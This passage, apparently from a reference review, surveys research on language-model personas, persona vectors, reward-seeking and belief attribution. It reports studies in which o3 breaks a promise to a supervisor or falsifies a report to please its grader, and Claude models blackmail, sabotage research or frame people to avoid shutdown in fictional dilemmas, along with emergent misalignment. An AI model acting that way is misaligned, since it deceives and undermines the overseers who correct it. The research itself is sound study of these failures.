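Marks and colleagues explain this by the kind of character the training examples suggest. To predict text well, a language model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write, so in pre-training it learns to simulate a wide range of personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers.

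On their account, training on a request $x$ and a reply $y$ makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In its strictest form, this works like updating on evidence:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Some made-up numbers show how this explains inoculation prompting. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 98% probability to a helpful Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The table shows the effect of one training example.

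| Training example | Chance that a helpful character writes it | Chance that a malicious character writes it | Probability of a malicious Assistant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody asked for | 1% | 80% | 62% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | 90% | 90% | 2% |

In the first case, a second example would raise the probability above 99%. In the second, no number of examples would change it, because both characters would do as the user asked.

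The strict form of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of different characters, is probably too simple. After thousands of examples, a helpful Assistant should have almost no probability left, yet Betley's models still gave many acceptable answers. A malicious character might sometimes give acceptable answers too, so this doesn't conclusively refute the strict form, but Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

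The less strict account still explains a surprising range of results. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. Habits of response can't easily explain this, because the training contained only statements about Pangolin and no examples of its responses.

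Some behaviour also seems to come from stories. When researchers prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". This goal is common in stories about AI takeovers, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

Most of these results were known before Marks and colleagues set out their model, so they are weaker evidence for it than successful predictions would be. But the model also implies predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to claim that it doesn't know them should make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to reply that it can't share them should not. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues comes closer to a test of the model. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a language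 model's pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Assistants also do things that hardly any character would do. Some that can handle advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also used automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although no such string would persuade a person.

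Marks and colleagues compare these cases to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the correct temperature. The line may also serve some purpose unrelated to portraying the character, and only this third possibility would count against the persona account. They think the assistants' strange mistakes mostly come from the model's limits, as if it were trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly. They think the gibberish strings exploit bugs in the model that corrupt the portrayal.

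That defence is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the account and all other behaviour is a failed portrayal, nothing could count against the account. The defence needs independent evidence of the model's limits. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it can't count them, it should also get them wrong when continuing a careful proofreader's text. If it counted correctly as the proofreader but wrongly as the Assistant, it would have the ability, and the Assistant's mistake would need another explanation.

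### Persona vectors

The persona account would be more than a useful description if researchers could find something inside the model that corresponds to a character trait. Several teams have looked for this with the steering method described at the start of this reference. A persona vector $v$ is the difference between a model's average activations when prompted to show a trait and when prompted to suppress it. Researchers can then measure how far any state $x$ of the model lies along that direction:

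$$\text{position} = \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), and has length 5. A state of (2, 1) has a position along the vector of (6 + 4)/5, or 2. Adding half the vector moves the state to (3.5, 3), with a position of 4.5.

Runjin Chen and colleagues computed such vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), a tendency to make things up, and other traits. Beckmann and Butlin report that the vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning. In work on emergent misalignment, adding activation along an "evil" direction made models misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. The answers of a model pushed in this direction included a wish for "domination" and a desire to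 invite Hitler to dinner.

This suggests how training on code could change answers about dinner guests. In some common kinds of fine-tuning, the model can learn to add a fixed list of numbers $b$ to its running total on every input. If $b = \alpha v$, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering with strength $\alpha$. Shifting the whole model along an existing direction may also fit the training data more easily than learning a separate behaviour for coding tasks. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues in which moving along persona directions reduced the training error faster than learning the narrow behaviour did.

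Another team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a representation the model already had, as the persona account predicts.

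Christina Lu and colleagues mapped a wider range of characters by prompting three models to play 275 roles, including analyst, librarian and ghost, and averaging the activations for each. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from roles like teacher and librarian to ones like ghost and demon. The ordinary assistant was near the teacher and librarian end. The same direction existed in the models before post-training, and shifting a model's activations away from the assistant's end made it answer as if it were not an AI. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, but in another it took 19. The averaging also removed differences between answers in the same role, so a few directions may account for much less of the variation between individual answers.

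Beckmann and Butlin think persona vectors act as early switches that select among ways of responding that the model already contains. They point out that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This fits their account, but we might see the same pattern for any abstract property, since by the last few layers little computation remains for it to influence.

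Several persona vectors also tend to change together in fine-tuning, and their directions overlap, so steering towards one trait can change another. A persona vector gives a disposition a physical basis in the model, but the vector's label is an interpretation, as is the label of any other feature.

### Is there anything besides the persona?

Even if the Assistant explains much of what a model does, the model might pursue goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an alien actor that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while this suits it. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to simulate in a way that serves a goal none of the characters has.

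They illustrate the intermediate view with two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose post-training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would give the same denial, but only Alice would be lying. Further questions might distinguish them. A lying Alice might lie about other subjects, while a model that has switched to Bob should know nothing else after 2020 in the same answer.

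Neural networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without imitating characters, as AlphaZero did. For language models, Marks and colleagues offer two reasons to expect personas to remain central. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. The second is that reusing the model's ability to simulate characters is a simpler way to produce a good assistant than building something new. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training and are unsure about the second.

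One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. In the experiment, a user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The user tosses a coin to choose between them, and the message breaks off just before the result. When asked to continue the user's text, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The effect held across many of the 50 versions tested. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each side about 50%.

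We would not expect a purely neutral predictor of text to favour one side of the coin, so this is evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view. It doesn't show that the model has goals separate from the Assistant's, because the preferences match the Assistant's and may have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations give little evidence for choosing among the less extreme views.

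### Siding with the grader

A rival explanation does not rely on characters. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version of this explanation, training just strengthens whatever earned a reward. The result could be a collection of narrow habits or one very general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

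*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, rather than merely repeating rewarded actions.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the effect of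 siding with the grader is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers double}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer double})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the log odds of $R$, as in the experiments on Leela. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to follow the grader. The documents had to set the grader against someone else. In earlier attempts with only one party's preferences, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so the experiment couldn't show whom they were trying to please.

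The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over fictional European laws. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

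They then switched from a question of style to one of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
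| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap comes from the drop in that rate when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Describing the model's character as honest or dishonest would not explain this, because the same model mostly kept or mostly broke its promises depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

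Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it measured the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader in three of the four kinds of task. They attribute this to weak training and the model's existing lean towards the grader. A single positive $\Delta$ may therefore be a poor measure of how much a model seeks reward. The rise during o3's training is better evidence because it comes from comparing versions of one model under the same method.

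Training on one kind of cheating can also lead to broader reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests followed the grader's preferred style much more than the original did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Pre-training text describes many people who will do anything for a good mark, and post-training might select such a persona. In that case, we would expect the model to show other traits of the same character, such as flattering people who have no influence on its score. We would have no reason to expect those traits if reward-seeking is a strategy that belongs to no character. The experiments with o3 don't test this.

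### How far does trained character spread?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads as easily as bad, as emergent misalignment might suggest. It used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

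The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, so the AI had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without the final step of rewriting the assistant's replies to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

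A model with a low score on the dilemmas may have become more ethical in general, or it may have learned to behave well in stories about being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Among the models they compared, the one trained on advice did best in the audits overall, so in this case the data least like the test produced the more general disposition.

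Training on documents can also change how a model generalises from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set attributed them to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second agreed more with pro-American political opinions.

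The preferences about cheese fitted both values, so the examples alone could not determine which one a model would learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw the same difficulty in the story of the tank detector. It also fits the persona account, which holds that an example's effect depends on which characters the model already assigned a high probability. Li and colleagues used the same method on dilemmas about an AI facing replacement. Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut one model's misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, and neither step alone reduced it nearly as much.

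In an October 2026 study, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues predicted in more detail where a change would spread. They based the prediction on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope. A language model that learned only the immediate reactions might therefore acquire the rest as well.

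The researchers wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone holding one of six beliefs about themselves. Three beliefs were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. They trained six versions of each of ten models, one per belief, and then gave them a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, also one per belief. On the kinds of question that the training had not covered, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%.

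Training generally shifted the models toward the specific belief they were trained on, rather than just making them gloomier or more cheerful. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift. The trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the replies with the same positive or negative tone, compared with the 33% expected if only the tone had changed. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians who sorted the replies also confused those two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

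The effect extended beyond the questionnaire. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly. The researchers had predicted this before testing. These models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions from Betley's study, while models known to show emergent misalignment did so for 8.9% to 17.4%. So narrow training can change a model's character widely without pushing it towards the same "evil" persona.

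The results support a disposition of limited strength, since the models chose the trained belief on only 31% to 41% of the untrained questions. Mixing in replies from a second belief weakened the effect, so commercial post-training, which mixes many aims and kinds of data, may spread a trait less reliably than a dataset built around a single belief. Wu and colleagues also note that, because the six beliefs follow Beck's categories, their results can't distinguish his theory from others that divide beliefs about the self in the same way.

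Attempts to spread good traits by reinforcement learning have had mixed results. OpenAI reported that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved their behaviour on various other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

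Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026. In his view, alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the successful experiments, which show that traits can spread widely under some conditions. But it means we can't infer that a model has a general disposition just because a developer trained for one. Someone has to test the model in situations unlike those in its training.

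### What dispositions leave out

A disposition usually gives a rate of behaviour across many cases, which doesn't explain why one case differs from the next. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of trials when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. The same disposition was present in the other 13%, so something else must explain why the model kept its promise in those. It may have interpreted the situation differently, or the random choice of words may have led its reasoning in another direction. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the steps behind a particular output, as in the work that traced "Dallas" to "Austin".

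Persona vectors don't explain why a model chooses Hitler in particular as a dinner guest. They may show that the model's state lies unusually far in the direction of "evil", but an evil character might choose many other guests. Choosing Hitler also requires knowing about historical figures and understanding the question, and neither is part of the trait.

The conditions that trigger a disposition are equally hard to establish. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training in harmless behaviour used ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why models that behaved well in conversation resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the problem, even though the tools were no help with the users' requests, so the availability of tools had apparently affected whether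 the models behaved well.

Højmark and colleagues therefore call a model reward-seeking only with respect to a specified range of inputs. But it can be hard to know which differences between inputs are relevant. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, a condition few people would have thought to list.

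## Beliefs as predictors of behaviour

We can use a disposition such as reward-seeking to predict how often a kind of behaviour will occur. To explain what a person did on one occasion, we usually cite a belief and a desire. A doctor orders a kidney test because she thinks the patient may have kidney disease and wants to catch it early. If she had the same desire but believed the patient's kidneys were healthy, she would have skipped the test. Whether explanations of this kind can be true of a language model depends partly on what a belief is.

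### What it takes to have a belief

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense when we treat it as a rational agent that has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Dennett's claim that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They apply the view to a character in a simulated town, run by a language model with an added memory and planning system. The character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

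Interpretationism seems to imply that a thermometer believes the temperature is 20 degrees. Dennett replies that talk of beliefs has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and that it adds nothing for a thermometer. For a language model, a record of every multiplication is already perfectly accurate, so an explanation in terms of beliefs has to be better in other ways, by being short and by applying to new cases.

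Dispositionalists hold a similar view. Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Because each definition refers to the other, a single action rarely reveals what someone believes or desires. For example, a doctor who orders no test may think the patient is healthy, or may not care whether the patient is healthy.

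Some philosophers set further conditions on belief. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, and counts a system with only some of the relevant dispositions as a borderline believer. Representationalists, probably the majority among philosophers of mind, require an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On their view a belief, like a feature, needs a vehicle inside the network, while for Davidson, Dennett and Stalnaker it is a pattern in what the system does or would do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) therefore examines internal representations and dispositions to act separately.

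### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. Every case involved something uncertain given the information available to the model.

| Domain | What the model reads | What is uncertain | A decision it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
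| Kidney disease | Facts about a person from a US health survey | Whether the person has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | Everything one innocent player could see | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | A description of a survey experiment | Whether condition A gives a higher average than condition B | Which condition to follow up first |

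Each case came with 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely the uncertain event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice of range. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. One of these left the standard for deciding to the model, and the remaining 12 fixed it in one of three ways. The prompt could state a threshold ("at least 20%"), say how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, or offer a bet. If a bet gains $r$ points when the event occurs and loses one point otherwise, someone with degree of belief $z$ expects to gain

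$$zr - (1 - z)$$

which is positive when $z$ is greater than $1/(r+1)$. A bet that gains four points is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 20%. By fixing what counts as a good outcome, these prompts stop differences in desire from passing for differences in belief.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $a$, the formula is

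$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where logit again means the log odds. Each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which stay the same for every case. Together they set the threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A larger $\beta$ means that the model switches more sharply from no to yes around that threshold. The numerical probability that the model reports is assumed to vary around $z$, which ties $z$ to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

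Suppose $z$ is 0.15 for some patient, so its log odds are −1.735. The prompt's instruction is to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 10%, and the fitted values are $\alpha = 6.59$ and $\beta = 3$. The right-hand side is 6.59 − 3 × 1.735, or about 1.39, which gives an 80% chance of recommending screening. The table extends this made-up example to the other thresholds in the experiment and adds a model with a much smaller $\beta$.

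| Threshold in the prompt | 5% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if $\beta = 3$ | 97% | 80% | 26% | 4% |
| Chance of "yes" if $\beta = 0.5$ | 65% | 56% | 46% | 37% |

Both models lean the right way at every threshold, but knowing the second model's belief hardly helps to predict what it will do.

The experiment is informative only if the formula is this simple. A number between 0 and 1 can store 13 yes-or-no decisions in its first 13 binary digits. A formula that looked up the right digit for each prompt would fit any decisions, even random ones, and nobody would call that number a belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore require $\beta$ to be positive, so that a higher $z$ never makes the model less likely to recommend screening. They also require $z$ to account for everything that the answers to a case have in common. When they allowed a second hidden number or a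 more flexible curve, the predictions did not detectably improve.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions in cases held out of the fitting. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, with an $R^2$ of 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower.

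The predictions also carried over to new kinds of prompt. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of setting a standard and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the third. They also tested changing the domain and the way of setting the standard at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered the cases almost perfectly, and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A fit that only summarised old answers would probably not predict new ones this well. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models.

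Asking a capable model usually reveals its $z$. For the best models, the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

Some of this success may come from easy cases, since almost any sensible method would rank an elderly patient with diabetes above a healthy young one. A good fit also shows only that a model's answers are consistent with each other, and its beliefs could still be false. More importantly, the models were prompted to reason in writing before answering. A capable model could estimate the risk afresh each time, write down "about 15%" and compare that with the threshold. One number would then predict all its answers even if the model kept no lasting belief about the patient. This would not be a problem for an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want to know what state carried the estimate.

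### When the wording changes the answer

A model that puts the risk at 15% but turns down a bet that is worth taking at anything above 10% may still have a settled belief. Under the formula, it could have the same $z$ in both cases and apply a higher threshold to bets. In the example above, lowering $\alpha$ from 6.59 to 4.16 raises the threshold from 10% to 20% and cuts the chance of a "yes" from 80% to 26%, with no change in belief.

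Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined this way.

Other experiments found much larger effects of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky choices in terms of what would be saved or what would be lost. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the wording was about losses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 models chose one option in a voting problem 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in a logically equivalent version.

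The contrast is partly due to Chandramouli and Gernand testing older models, such as GPT-4o. The tasks also differ. Most of Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts include a standard for the decision, so a given belief implies a correct decision. A choice between a safe option and a gamble leaves open how much risk to accept, and the wording may affect how much risk the model accepts rather than what it believes about the facts. People's choices often depend on such wording too, so this effect alone doesn't show that a system has no beliefs.

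### Do models have consistent preferences?

Explanations by belief also need desires, and outside an experiment no prompt fixes them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies randomly around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ then depends on how large the gap between the averages is compared with the random variation:

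$$\Pr(\text{model chooses } x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

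Some models kept picking "A" even after Mazeika and colleagues swapped the two outcomes. The researchers treated this as a way of expressing indifference and counted it as a 50–50 preference. This improved the formula's predictions of other choices, which supports their interpretation. But the models would make the same choices if they had a weak preference and a habit of picking "A" overrode it.

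Later studies support part of this account. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that between 95.7% and 100% of the choices checked for cycles were consistent. The models failed a different condition, that adding an option should not change the relative chances of choosing the original ones.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a model prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, a single noisy ranking implies it should prefer A to C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this condition without creating a cycle. All seven models tested broke it more often than chance could explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but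 the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, though one was enough for some models and tasks. The researchers say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

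There is similar evidence from models' judgements of what a person would pay for flights, hotels and apartments. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce these judgements. This finding is more relevant to how well models represent other people's desires than to whether models have desires of their own.

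Preferences also depend on the task. Mazeika and colleagues found them stable when they reworded or translated the question, or put unrelated code in front of it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double. We can therefore predict that a model will prefer saving a life to receiving money, but we shouldn't treat "ten American lives for one Japanese life" as a fixed fact about it. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its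 estimate of what the reader expects. For example, a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing as a typical poster would.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) pose the most serious challenge in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the texts.

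| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, so they weren't already at their limit. They also didn't simply ignore the promised outcome, since harmful ones made the texts worse, though that may be a trained reaction. But promising an outcome they had consistently chosen made no detectable difference. By Stalnaker's definition, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to bring it about. The rankings predict what a model will choose when asked, but on this evidence they don't predict how hard it will work, so they are a poor basis for explaining behaviour outside the questionnaire.

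### Whose belief is it?

Even when a belief predicts answers well, it isn't obvious what has the belief. It could be the fixed weights that serve every user, the model as it runs in a single conversation, or a persona that appears in many conversations.

Smolin and Wilder examined how much a model's beliefs depend on the model itself and how much on the single conversation. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the uncertain event, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict those given after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece did. So the weights make some beliefs likely, and a conversation can change those beliefs.

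The case for attributing beliefs and preferences to personas rests on measurements of a network's activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strongly active for phishing. Another team found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depended on the persona. If this is typical, we need to specify the persona when we say that a model believes something.

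An interpretationist attributes beliefs to whichever unit gives the best predictions without dividing the system too finely. That unit may differ between uses. Someone who wants to predict what a model will generally say about kidney disease can attribute beliefs to its weights, but predicting its next reply in a long conversation requires knowing the beliefs it has formed in that conversation.

### Looking for attitudes inside the network

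Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis instead asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires if we knew every physical fact about him. This is a thought experiment for people, but it is closer to a practical task for neural networks, because researchers can record their weights and activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes attempting this task.

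Chalmers argues that a list of active features is not enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the whole statement would not show the system's attitude towards it. A system that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal. Chalmers therefore wants a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log would therefore have to be limited to active or important attitudes.

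The information an internal state carries and the way the network uses it can both show what the state represents. Some belief-like states are supported by both kinds of evidence. Researchers used probes to read the board from a network trained on Othello. When they changed its activations so that a black disc on one square registered as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Another state, found in Claude, may be an intention. Asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", Claude activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the line. Beckmann and Butlin point out that, much like an intention, the feature came before the action, guided it and helped to bring about the result it represented.

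These examples are still far from a thought log. Probes require cases where researchers already know the right answer, and these are easy to find for a board game but hard to find for most of what a model discusses. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that researchers weren't looking for, but they don't show how the concepts combine into a statement. Neither method has an established way to tell a goal from a belief. Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He does not claim that attitudes give the only good explanation or always the best one. He also allows a looser sense of "attitude", in which even a thermostat has a goal, to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds.

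Examining a model's internal representations matters most when the model might be hiding something. If a model represented a player as the werewolf but always answered as though that player were innocent, its answers would be consistent with one another, and Smolin and Wilder's method would recover the belief it was pretending to have. A probe might find that the model represented the player as the werewolf.

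The two approaches could also support each other. Researchers could use the $z$ inferred from a model's answers to search its activations for a state that varies with $z$. They could then replace that state for a high-risk patient with the one from a low-risk patient, and check whether the reported probability and all 13 decisions changed as the formula predicts. If they all changed this way, the belief would be a common cause of the answers in Davies's sense. If only the reported probability changed, the model would be making its decisions in some other way, even if $z$ had predicted them well.

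## What models report about their own decisions

One can also ask a model how it reached an answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, researchers asked how it had done so. Its response described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The circuit that produced the answer instead estimated the sum's rough size and found its last digit in parallel, without carrying.

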